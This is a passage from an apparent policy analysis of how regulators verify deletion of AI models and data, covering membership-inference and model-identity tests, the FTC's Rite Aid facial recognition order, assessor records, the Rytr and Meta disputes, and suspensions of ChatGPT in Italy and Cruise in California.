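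It is difficult to test whether a large language model was trained on a particular document, because each document is usually used only once or a few times in training. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They scored the test by the probability that it ranks a random training document above a random unused one, so guessing would score 0.5. Under typical training conditions, no model's score reached 0.7, and the largest model's was only 0.553. Repetition made detection easier, with the score for one small model rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. A company that trains repeatedly on a limited collection of photographs may therefore be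 easier to catch than one that trains a chatbot on the web.

Auditors do much better testing many records at once than testing one. Suppose a test flags 5% of the records that an operator used in training and 1% of those it did not use. If the auditor initially sees a 10% chance that a particular record was used, a flag raises that chance only to about 36%. The test also misses 95% of the used records, so the absence of a flag is very weak evidence that a record was not used.

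Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 records from the forbidden collection and gets 50 flags. If the operator had used none of the records, the expected number of flags would be 10, with a standard deviation of about 3, and the probability of getting 50 or more would be less than one in a billion billion. With only 100 records, the expected number would be one, and five or more flags would occur by chance in only about one in 300 audits.

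This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the 1,000 records instead consist of 20 groups of 50 near-duplicates, and the test always flags all or none of a group, the expected number of false flags is still 10, but a single falsely flagged group produces 50. About 18% of innocent operators would have at least one group flagged. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) notes that a test's estimates for different records are often interdependent, and presents a method that limits the expected share of false accusations among the flagged records.

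To establish the 1% false alarm rate, the auditor also needs records that closely resemble the suspect ones but that the operator certainly did not use. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the language model OLMo 2, a few dozen documents gave good support for a claim that the developer had used a whole collection, but most long documents were hard to identify individually. Differences in subject matter between the suspect and comparison documents could also look like evidence of training, and testing more documents did not remove that error.

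*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that most such evidence is unsound for this reason, but describes an exception that requires preparation. Before publishing a collection, its owner writes, say, 1,000 similar random strings and includes one, chosen at random. If a model later assigns that string a higher likelihood than the other 999, the chance of this happening by coincidence is exactly one in 1,000, whatever else the model was trained on. The method would not help the Ever users, who had already uploaded their photos.

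An operator that really did retrain will want evidence that its model was not trained on a given dataset. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) proposes a test for this. Pooling results across records helps here too. In the example, only 10 flags among 1,000 records would be strong evidence that the model was not trained on them, because a model that was should produce about 50. The conclusion holds only if the operator has not tampered with the outputs, which a regulator can't assume.

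All these tests need the records and access to the model. A deletion order can take away both by requiring the company to erase the data and take the model out of service. Unless the regulator, an assessor or the people concerned keep a sample of the data, nobody can later test whether a replacement model used it.

### Tests of which model is running

An operator could also keep a forbidden model in service under another name. Research on this problem mostly concerns customers who fear they are paying for an expensive model and getting a cheap one, but the same methods apply here. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test in which an auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy, then checks whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution.

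*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that such tests have trouble distinguishing closely related models. Earlier work had identified the source of a text correctly about 98% of the time when the models were unrelated. When Cai and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself was also unreliable, since an operator can instruct it to give another name. The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are stronger evidence, but many services don't disclose them.

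Mislabelled models are common among unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, according to *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Of 24 model services from three resellers, 11 failed an identity test and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, one Google model answered about 84% correctly through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that a service that passes once may later run a different model.

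Honest companies can fail these tests too. *CertClaim* (2026) observes that most of the tests compare a service with one fixed configuration of the model, so an ordinary change to the model's settings or instructions can look like a substitution. A regulator could therefore use a failed test as grounds for an inspection, but should hesitate to impose a penalty on that basis alone.

### Copies, descendants and imitations

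Outside tests work only on models that the auditor can find and query. The auditor cannot query a copy on a disconnected drive or one that a former customer runs privately.

Further training changes a model's answers, so a test calibrated on the original may miss its fine-tuned descendants. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a method that can still identify some of them, because language models memorise later training examples better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the data at random, only models derived from that training run should show a pattern of memorisation that matches its order. Among more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two model families, the probability of a coincidental match was around one in 100 million or less in all but six cases. The method needs the original training order, which an operator could be required to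 give to an assessor before deleting the model.

Tests for a deleted model may miss a new model trained on its outputs. Suppose a company uses a face recognition model trained on forbidden photographs to label a million lawfully obtained ones, then trains a new model on those labels. A membership test for the forbidden photographs may correctly find nothing, because the new model was never trained on them, although much of its ability comes from them. An identity test may also fail, because the new model has different weights and somewhat different behaviour. Whether the new model counts as derived from the forbidden data is a legal question, but to answer it a regulator first needs the company's records of how it made the labels.

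### Logs, signed records and inspection

Most proposed remedies therefore start before any dispute. A developer can log its data sources, code and intermediate versions as it trains, sign the log cryptographically and deposit it with an outsider. The signature prevents the operator from quietly rewriting the log after learning which data a regulator objects to, but it doesn't make the log true. Thudi and colleagues warn that an unalterable log is not enough, because the operator could present a second, invented run. An auditor would also need evidence that the data came from the sources listed in the log, and that the logged run produced the model in service.

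Cryptographic proofs could supply part of the evidence that a model is gone. *zkUnlearner* (2025) lets an operator prove that it carried out an unlearning procedure without revealing the data or the model, and defends against known ways of forging the records. Cai and colleagues suggest using secure hardware that certifies the software inside it to show which model is running. They expect this to slow a large model much less than cryptographic proofs would, but providers have to agree to install the hardware. Neither technique can detect a copy that the operator runs on other machines.

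That leaves physical inspection, including searches of storage, purchase records for computing power and interviews with staff. Inspectors can also repeat statistical checks. Lin and colleagues model audits in which an operator chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, knowing that thorough unlearning makes its product worse, and an auditor chooses how many tests to run. If the operator's ε is 0.5, a single test detects the remaining influence at most about 39% of the time, and five independent tests raise that maximum to about 92%. The real gain would be smaller because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, tests of the same model often share errors.

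They also found that regulators get better value from announcing how intensively they will inspect than from keeping it secret, because the operator then unlearns more thoroughly in advance. But in their model, the regulator stops testing if a test costs more than the fine it is expected to bring in, and an operator that expects no tests has no financial reason to unlearn anything.

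## 2023: The Rite Aid order and what became of it

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in some of its shops to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC (2023) described the system in its complaint, whose allegations Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied. The company had put at least tens of thousands of people on a watchlist and trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Many of the pictures were poor stills from security cameras. The software scored how closely customers' faces matched those on the watchlist and sent an alert to employees' phones when a score passed a set threshold. Alerts usually omitted the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one. Most watchlist entries came with an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

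Employees recorded thousands of false alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, even though they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts. More than 5,000 alerts in those months came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the list. A picture that a Bronx store added in May 2020 set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of the system's total for that period. Over 99% of the picture's alerts were in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of its alerts, and although every recorded outcome was "Bad Match", the picture stayed on the list.

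After one false match, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with about 20% of Rite Aid's stores overall.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before or after installing it. In its contract, the first vendor disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

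According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Rite Aid replied that the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores and that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating. The FTC alleged that the company stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent. Both accounts may be true, and under either one Rite Aid had already stopped using facial recognition, so the order had no active system to halt.

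### The terms of the order

A federal judge signed the settlement on February 23, 2024. The FTC's *Decision* of March 5 then replaced a 2010 data security order, which the agency had accused Rite Aid of violating. The new terms, in the *Decision and Order*, were to last 20 years.

The five-year ban on facial recognition covered shops, pharmacies and retail websites, and would have run until about March 2029. The conditional clause covered a wider class of systems, including any that used people's voices or the way they walked for security or surveillance. During the ban, the clause could apply only to systems that did not use faces. It would have applied to facial recognition only if Rite Aid resumed using it after the ban ended.

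Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its own images and models and 60 days to identify the outside parties that had received them. It had to send each party the complaint and the order, tell it to delete the material, demand written confirmation, and forward any reply to the FTC within ten days. Government bodies were exempt, so a police force could keep its copies. The order may have bound vendors that were working with Rite Aid, but other recipients could apparently ignore the demand.

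Rite Aid had to set up a monitoring programme before running any new biometric system. It had to assess in writing how the system might harm customers, before switching it on and at least every 12 months afterwards. The assessment had to consider what would happen to people the system misidentified, what data the developer had trained it on, where the stores were, and whether customers could avoid the system and still shop there. Rite Aid had to test the system on the same schedule, using people who had expressly consented, and measure how often it was wrong.

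Several terms address specific failures described in the complaint. At least once a month, Rite Aid had to review its watchlist and remove any picture associated with two or more wrong results. Staff had marked up to about 30 of the Bronx picture's alerts as bad, so a monthly review would probably have removed it after a few hundred alerts. Staff also had to learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Rite Aid had to notify customers in writing when it put them on the list or acted against them, unless safety or the nature of the incident prevented it. It had seven days to acknowledge a customer's complaint and another 30 to answer it.

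The order set no maximum error rate, so Provision III.G, the conditional clause, determined whether a system was good enough.

### The stop clause

Under Provision III.G, Rite Aid must not deploy a biometric system, and must discontinue one already in use, if either of these conditions holds:

- **Evidence.** Rite Aid does not possess "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that is sufficient, by the standards of the relevant fields and in light of all the relevant research, to substantiate that the system's outputs "are likely to be accurate".
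- **Harm.** Rite Aid has "reason to believe" that its use of the system creates or contributes to a risk that inaccurate outputs will cause consumers substantial physical, financial or reputational injury, discrimination, stigma or severe emotional distress, and the risks "are not substantially and timely eliminated by modifications to the Program".

The evidence condition requires a stop even if nobody has complained. Rite Aid's old system would have failed it from the first day, because the company had no test results.

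The harm condition gives the company more leeway, because the company may keep the system running while it attempts a repair. The order sets no deadline for the repair and does not define how much risk may remain once the company has "substantially" eliminated it.

The harm condition also covers only harm from errors. Suppose a system correctly recognises a woman who once stole a sandwich, and employees announce this to everyone in the shop. The wider monitoring programme requires Rite Aid to address that risk, but the incident would not trigger the stop because the match was accurate.

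The prohibition in III.G implicitly ends once Rite Aid has the missing evidence or has dealt with the risk. The company does not need the FTC's permission to switch the system back on.

### What "likely to be accurate" means

Suppose stores with facial recognition receive 1,000,000 visits, 100 of them by people on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of those 100 visits and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest.

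| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Listed visitors | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other visitors | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All visits | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The system gives the right result on about 99.9% of visits, but only 90 of its 1,090 alerts, about 8%, are right. An employee who acts on an alert will confront the wrong person more than nine times out of ten.

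The order's definitions give some support to both figures. An "Output" includes a match, an alert or a "determination", and software that finds no match has arguably determined that a visitor is not on the list. The definition of an inaccurate output also expressly includes false negatives. On this reading, the company could count all 1,000,000 visits and report 99.9%. But a system that never raised an alert would catch nobody and still score higher than the real one, at 99.99%.

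In other parts of the order, "Output" makes more sense if it means an alert. Rite Aid must document, for each output, any decision about whether it was inaccurate and what staff did because of it. Rite Aid could manage that for 1,090 alerts, but requiring it for a million visits would be absurd. The complaint also supports this reading, since the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had no reasonable basis to believe "that any given match alert was likely to be accurate". The reading that gives 8% therefore seems better, though a company facing contempt proceedings could still reasonably argue that the duty was ambiguous.

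If "likely" means more often than not, the system in the example needs fewer than 90 false alerts. Its false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to below 0.009%, or about one visit in 11,000. The same software would also pass, with no change to that rate, if listed people made more than about one visit in 900 instead of one in 10,000. A vendor's laboratory score therefore cannot show whether a system would pass, because the result also depends on the share of the shop's visits made by listed people.

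It also depends on the length of the watchlist. If the list has 20,000 pictures and the software compares every visitor with all of them, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per visit requires an error rate of only about one in 20 million per comparison. Enrolling as many people as possible makes the required error rate harder to achieve. If each store instead uses only the tenth of the list that comes from nearby stores, false alerts fall to about 100. If listed people seldom shop far from home, there are still nearly 90 true alerts, so about 47% of alerts are right. This change brings the system close to the threshold without better software.

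Human checking could prevent many false alerts from hurting anyone, but it would not make the alerts more accurate. Because the order defines an output as something the machine generates, careful checking by employees helps Rite Aid meet the harm condition but not the evidence condition. Even if Rite Aid persuaded a court that 99.9% was the right figure, it might still have to stop using the system. A thousand wrongly flagged customers would be good reason to believe that the system could cause substantial harm, unless staff reliably caught the mistakes.

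### Who judges and who checks

Rite Aid makes the first decision under both conditions. It designates the employees who run the monitoring programme, conducts or commissions the tests, and decides whether the results are good enough. It gives the written assessment to its board at least once a year. Each year, the chief executive or another senior officer must certify to the FTC that the company has carried out the order and has corrected or disclosed every serious breach it knows of.

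The FTC can check compliance using investigative powers like those in the Everalbum order. It can demand records and sworn reports on 14 days' notice and question company officials under oath. Rite Aid must keep the material behind each assessment for five years, but the order does not require it to send the FTC its biometric test results unless the agency asks.

Provision IX requires an outside assessor to examine Rite Aid's information security every two years. As under the 2019 Facebook order, the assessor cannot rely on management's word alone and must identify the evidence behind each finding. The FTC can reject the company's choice of assessor. None of these requirements applies to the biometric programme, which leaves Rite Aid alone to judge whether the system flags the right people.

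### The record of outside assessors

Outside assessors had a poor record under the FTC's 2012 privacy order against Facebook. The company chose PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), whose reports in 2013, 2015 and 2017 all found that Facebook's privacy controls were working with "sufficient effectiveness", according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. The first report did include a caveat about device makers' access to users' data.

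The 2017 report covered the two years to February 2017. Cambridge Analytica collected Facebook users' data from 2014 to 2016, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, and the estimated number of people affected later rose to 87 million. Facebook already knew about the misuse when PwC submitted the report, according to Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook*.

PwC based its conclusion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion". According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, former FTC official Megan Gray argued that this could make an assessment circular, because the assessor certifies a company's programme on the strength of the company's own assertion that it is reasonable. William Kovacic, a former Republican commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do oversight "on the cheap".

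PwC reached a very different conclusion in June 2019, while the FTC was investigating Facebook. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC could not complete its work, but said it would otherwise have found the controls insufficiently effective. The scandal and the investigation probably made PwC more careful. Stricter wording cannot explain the change, because the 2012 order was still in force.

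The FTC's settlement with Facebook that year tightened the rules for assessors, and a new firm, Protiviti, took over. Its first report found significant "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme (Swift, 2021, *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*), but also credited Facebook with substantial investment. This suggests that an assessor can produce useful criticism when it has to gather its own evidence, although this was only one report, written under intense public scrutiny.

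By January 2020, PwC, Rite Aid's assessor under the 2010 order, had told the company that it was not consistently rechecking its vendors' data security. By January 2022, Protiviti, another of its assessors, had repeated the warning and added others. The FTC used these findings in its complaint nearly four years after PwC's warning. Nothing in the 2010 order required Rite Aid to suspend anything because of what the assessors found.

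### The proposed pause on Meta's new products

In May 2023 the FTC asked Meta, Facebook's parent company, to show why the agency should not tighten the privacy order that had taken effect in 2020. One proposed term would have stopped Meta from launching products until an assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no gaps or weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *FTC Seeks To Prohibit Facebook From Harnessing Minors' Data*. Another would have barred the company from making money from data about users under 18. A Meta spokesperson called the proposal a "political stunt".

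Under the existing order, Meta itself reviews the privacy risks of each new or modified product, as an October letter from the Center for Digital Democracy (2025), an advocacy group, explains. The proposal would have barred Meta from launching a product until an outside assessor had finished reviewing it and found no problem. The Rite Aid clause, by contrast, lets an operator go ahead without asking anyone if it believes its evidence is adequate.

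The proposed condition was very demanding, because almost any privacy programme at a company of Meta's size will have some weakness. An honest assessor might have blocked new products indefinitely. An assessor that wanted to keep its client would have had a strong reason to overlook small faults or relabel them. A requirement to fix only serious weaknesses would have been easier to apply honestly. The pause would also have left Meta's existing products running, however bad the assessor's findings were.

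The evidence for the proposal came largely from Protiviti's first report, according to *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from "Monetizing" Minors' Data*, an analysis by the law firm Kelley Drye. Before the FTC ruled on the proposal, Meta argued that only a federal court could revise the settlement, because a judge had approved it in 2020.

Judge Timothy Kelly ruled in November 2023 that he had no jurisdiction over Meta's agreement with the FTC. In January 2025 the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* rejected Meta's argument that the agency lacked the power to modify consent orders. On May 16, 2025, a federal appeals court reversed Kelly's ruling. It held that the trial court's 2020 order included the attached FTC terms, so the trial court kept jurisdiction to enforce them, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2025).

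Meta then renewed its attempt to stop the FTC. The government was still opposing this attempt in April 2026 (Yuan and Swift, 2026, *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening*). A Meta lawyer has since told the trial court that the court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). More than three years after the FTC proposed the pause, there is no sign that it has taken effect.

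The dispute could also affect other orders, such as Rite Aid's, which has the same structure, with the FTC's terms attached to a court order. The judge retained jurisdiction to interpret, modify and enforce that order. If Meta wins, the FTC may find it harder to tighten such orders by itself. However, the appeals court's reasoning might help the agency enforce the attached terms through contempt.

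### Rite Aid closes

Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, two months before the settlement. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania therefore provided that its order would create no contingent liability and would not prevent the company from distributing all its assets. The company emerged from bankruptcy in September 2024, then filed again in May 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). It closed its last 89 stores in autumn 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*).

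The order had been in force for about 19 months and the five-year ban had more than three years left to run, so the conditional clause never applied to the technology that had prompted it. The clause could have stopped another biometric system during those months, but there is no public record that Rite Aid deployed one or that the FTC ever invoked III.G. The FTC still lists the case as pending.

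The order binds Rite Aid's "successors and assigns", which could include companies that bought its stores. The pharmacy chain CVS now operates 63 former Rite Aid and Bartell Drugs stores in three western states, and has taken over prescription files from 626 pharmacies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Buying some of a bankrupt company's assets does not necessarily make the buyer its legal successor. If CVS is a successor, the ban and the conditional clause could extend to its whole chain, because the order covers every retail business that a bound company runs. The FTC does not appear to have claimed that the order binds CVS.

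Because Rite Aid went out of business, the order is poor evidence about whether conditional clauses work. Nobody learned whether the company would have switched off a profitable system, or whether the FTC would have noticed if it had not. The closures also show a weakness in clauses that bind one named company. The duty can disappear with the company, while other retailers can still buy the same technology from the same vendors.

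### The FTC reopens its AI orders

An order can also end early because the regulator changes its mind. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The first result, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, came on December 22, 2025, when the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool.

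The FTC had accused Rytr of offering a service that could generate large numbers of false customer reviews. In December 2024 the agency approved a settlement order that banned the company from offering any AI service for writing reviews. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC adopted much of the dissent's reasoning in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. The complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review written with the tool, and the tool had legitimate uses, such as drafting honest reviews. The FTC concluded that Rytr had broken no law and that the 2024 order therefore protected nobody.

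The agency said it would still act against companies that used AI to break the law or misled customers about what their AI could do. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, inferred that the FTC would now require evidence of harm to consumers before calling an AI product unfair.

By that standard, the Rite Aid order has a much stronger basis. The FTC alleged thousands of false alerts, wrongful searches and calls to the police, whereas its case against Rytr depended on what customers might do with the tool. An outright ban is also easier to criticize as a burden on innovation than a conditional clause, which lets a company with an accurate system keep using it. Still, none of the three commissioners who approved the Rite Aid order took part in the Rytr decision, and the present FTC might view a clause differently if it required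 a company to stop before anyone had been hurt.

The FTC cancelled Rytr's order under the same legal power it had invoked to tighten Meta's. It may reopen an order when facts or law have changed or when the public interest requires it, and it claims broad discretion to decide what the public interest is. Because Rytr agreed to the cancellation, the FTC did not have to give it a chance to object. An operator under a conditional clause can therefore try to persuade the regulator that the order should never have existed, instead of meeting the exit condition.

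In June 2026 another company, X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, asked the FTC to cancel an order over its use of data for advertising. According to MediaPost's *Musk To FTC* (2026), the company argued that the terms were "imposed on a company that no longer exists".

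## 2023 to 2026: Regulators suspend running AI services

No system was running for the Rite Aid order to halt. But since 2023, regulators in Europe, the United States and Asia have suspended AI services that people were using, sometimes within hours. Before these orders, a harmful system usually stopped because its owner withdrew it.

### How organisations came to drop harmful algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 algorithms that critics had campaigned to shut down, including welfare formulas, hiring tools and chatbots. When the paper was written, 24 had been abandoned and 16 were still in use. In most of the 24 cases, an organisation that built or used the algorithm chose to stop.

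The researchers started from cases they knew, reviewed three databases of AI incidents up to the end of 2023, asked experts and searched for cases outside Western countries. They then picked 40 that covered many fields and had enough public documentation, and stopped adding cases when new ones raised no new themes. This is a reasonable way to learn how such campaigns unfold, but 24 out of 40 isn't a general rate of abandonment, since systems that attract little publicity leave little to study. The count is also generous because it includes PredPol, a tool that predicts where crime will happen, which some police departments dropped and others kept.

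The 16 surviving systems do not show how often owners made repairs, because some owners changed nothing and many others tried a repair before giving up. Epic, a medical software company, kept its tool for predicting sepsis but rebuilt it with different inputs after outside investigators found flaws.

When a court or regulator forced an AI system to shut down, the process usually took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to reach a settlement over an algorithm that had cut home care. Johnson and colleagues count the ban on Rite Aid among these forced shutdowns. They also found that a stopped product often reappears. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities.

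Courts are slow partly because they normally decide whether a system is unlawful before they stop it. Most of the regulators in the cases below had the power to stop a service first and investigate afterwards.

| Service and place | From order to halt | Who decided on the return | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy (2023) | About a day | Data protection authority | Back after four weeks |
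| Cruise, California (2023) | Same day | Vehicle licensing agency | Never regained its driverless permits |
| Grok, Indonesia (2026) | Same day | Communications ministry | Back after about three weeks |
| Grok, Malaysia (2026) | Same day | Communications regulator | Back after 12 days |
| Clearview AI, France (2022) | No known halt | Data protection authority | Penalties for delay |

### ChatGPT in Italy

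On March 20, 2023, a data breach at ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency procedure to restrict OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. The order relied on Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante cited the breach and also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal ground for training on it, and did not check users' ages.

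OpenAI cut off Italian users the next day. It could identify them by location, so the stop did not affect other countries, unlike the later US directive on Anthropic's models, which ended up affecting every user.

The order was initially to last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law, according to AGI's news report *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on April 5 and asked it to lift the restriction. On April 11 the board replaced the vague condition with nine specific measures in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante would suspend the stop as soon as OpenAI completed seven of them, which were due by April 30.

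Under these seven measures, OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, and show it to users before they signed up. It had to provide online tools that let people object to that use and correct false statements about themselves, or erase their data if correction was technically impossible. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data and rely instead on consent or "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent when a company's reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. It also had to ask users in Italy for their age and turn away minors.

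ChatGPT returned on April 28, 17 days after the Garante listed its terms. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* mentions a new form that let people across the EU, not just in Italy, refuse to have their data used for training.

The order did not require a separate ruling before OpenAI restarted the service. The Garante invited OpenAI to report on what it had done and kept the power to step in again if the work was inadequate. In practice, OpenAI waited for the Garante's public agreement.

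All seven measures concerned notices, forms, legal grounds and access. None required OpenAI to test its model, retrain it or remove anything from it. The age check was especially weak because it screened people "on the basis of the inputted age", so a child could pass by typing an earlier year of birth. The fix was narrow, but the regulator had specified it and OpenAI complied.

The remaining two measures were due after the service could return. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15 and submit a plan for real age verification by May 31. The Garante later accused OpenAI of failing to run the campaign. A regulator has the most leverage while a service is offline, so it needs some other sanction to enforce measures due after the restart.

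### The fine and the Irish subsidiary

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that the company had not reported the data breach to the regulator, had not shown a legal ground for training before starting it, and had not run the campaign. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's ordinary court, annulled the whole decision, including the fine, without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. The court held that the Garante had lost jurisdiction over the case to Ireland's data protection authority. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company whose main or only European base is in one country deals mainly with that country's authority on cross-border matters.

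OpenAI had told the court that it incorporated its Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, six days before the Italian suspension order. But Ireland's data protection authority did not formally recognise the subsidiary as the company's European base until February 15, 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened its sanction proceedings.

The Garante argued that OpenAI had completed the violations before Ireland took over, and that only cases about continuing violations had to be transferred. It had sent Ireland its files on those. The court rejected the distinction. Under an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if no final decision has been made. According to the opinion, the issue arises "mainly" with continuing violations, but the court read this as not excluding completed ones. The court added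 that an authority's competence should not depend on first determining what kind of violation had occurred.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis of the ruling, finds this reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap around a product's launch. The concern is serious because a company could launch across Europe without a base there, wait for investigations to begin and then move them all to one regulator of its choice. A deliberate attempt to avoid the Italian stop seems unlikely in OpenAI's case, since the subsidiary already existed, but the effect was similar. The ruling left Ireland free to take up the case. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported in March that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

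Regulators' power to stop a service is more secure than their power to punish its provider. OpenAI had challenged only the 2024 decision, so the court did not review the original stop. The court also mentioned Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures for up to three months in an emergency, even when another country has the lead. The four-week ChatGPT stop would have been well within that limit.

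The Cross-Border Data Forum argues that the temporary ban achieved more than the fine, because OpenAI changed its product within weeks. The dates support this, although the investigations that other countries opened that spring must have added to the pressure.

Ireland has got companies to stop without issuing an order. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train language models on Europeans' public posts. It resumed almost a year later with better notices, an easier way to object and some identifying details removed. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the country's High Court to stop X from using European users' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September.

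That promise covered only posts collected between May 7 and August 1, 2024. An operator can keep such a promise and continue the same practice with newer data. In April 2025 the Irish authority opened a new inquiry into Grok's training on Europeans' posts.

### Cruise and the missing footage

The Garante could see most of what it objected to by opening ChatGPT and reading OpenAI's website, but a regulator of driverless cars depends much more on the car company's recordings.

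On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, moving another 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to The Drive's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxi Operations Over Risk to Public Safety*.

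The following day, Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. In its order suspending Cruise's driverless testing permit, the DMV wrote that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the missing footage, and received it on October 13.

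On October 24 the DMV suspended that permit and a second one, which allowed Cruise to offer driverless rides to the public. Both suspensions took effect immediately. State rules require the department to act immediately when a company's practices endanger people on public roads. They also allow suspension if a manufacturer "has misrepresented any information related to safety" of its vehicles. The DMV relied on both grounds to suspend the second permit and said the omission had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe.

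Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the whole recording to regulators but had trouble with their internet connection. They also did not point out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence an investigation by the US vehicle safety regulator.

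The missing footage delayed the suspension by ten days at most. Cruise's cars ran for 22 days between the crash and the suspension, and the DMV had the whole recording for the last 11 of those days. The omission also gave the DMV an extra legal ground for the suspension and a reason to distrust Cruise's later assurances.

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) noted that suspensions have "no set time". The department told Cruise which steps it must take before applying to get the permits back, and the DMV alone would decide whether Cruise had satisfied it. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

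Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars across the United States. In November, about five weeks after the crash, it recalled 950 vehicles to install software that would make a car stay still after a similar crash. The DMV did not reinstate the permits when this fix was ready. Its condition covered more than the software fault, because the department also had to be able to believe what Cruise told it.

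Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, which also licenses robotaxi services; $1.5 million to the federal vehicle safety regulator; and $500,000 under its agreement with prosecutors. These sums were small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company. The suspension hurt Cruise far more. It lost its main market, and its chief executive resigned within a month. When GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, Cruise had still not regained its driverless permits in California. The suspension was probably only part of the cause, since GM had other reasons to leave, including the cost of competing.

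### A system inside Denmark's police intelligence service

An overseer that inspects an organisation from inside relies less on what the organisation chooses to show. TET, the body that oversees Denmark's intelligence services, checks how they handle personal data. In its annual report on the military intelligence service, TET (2026) describes what it examined and how many cases of data handling broke the rules. It reports separately on PET, the police intelligence service.

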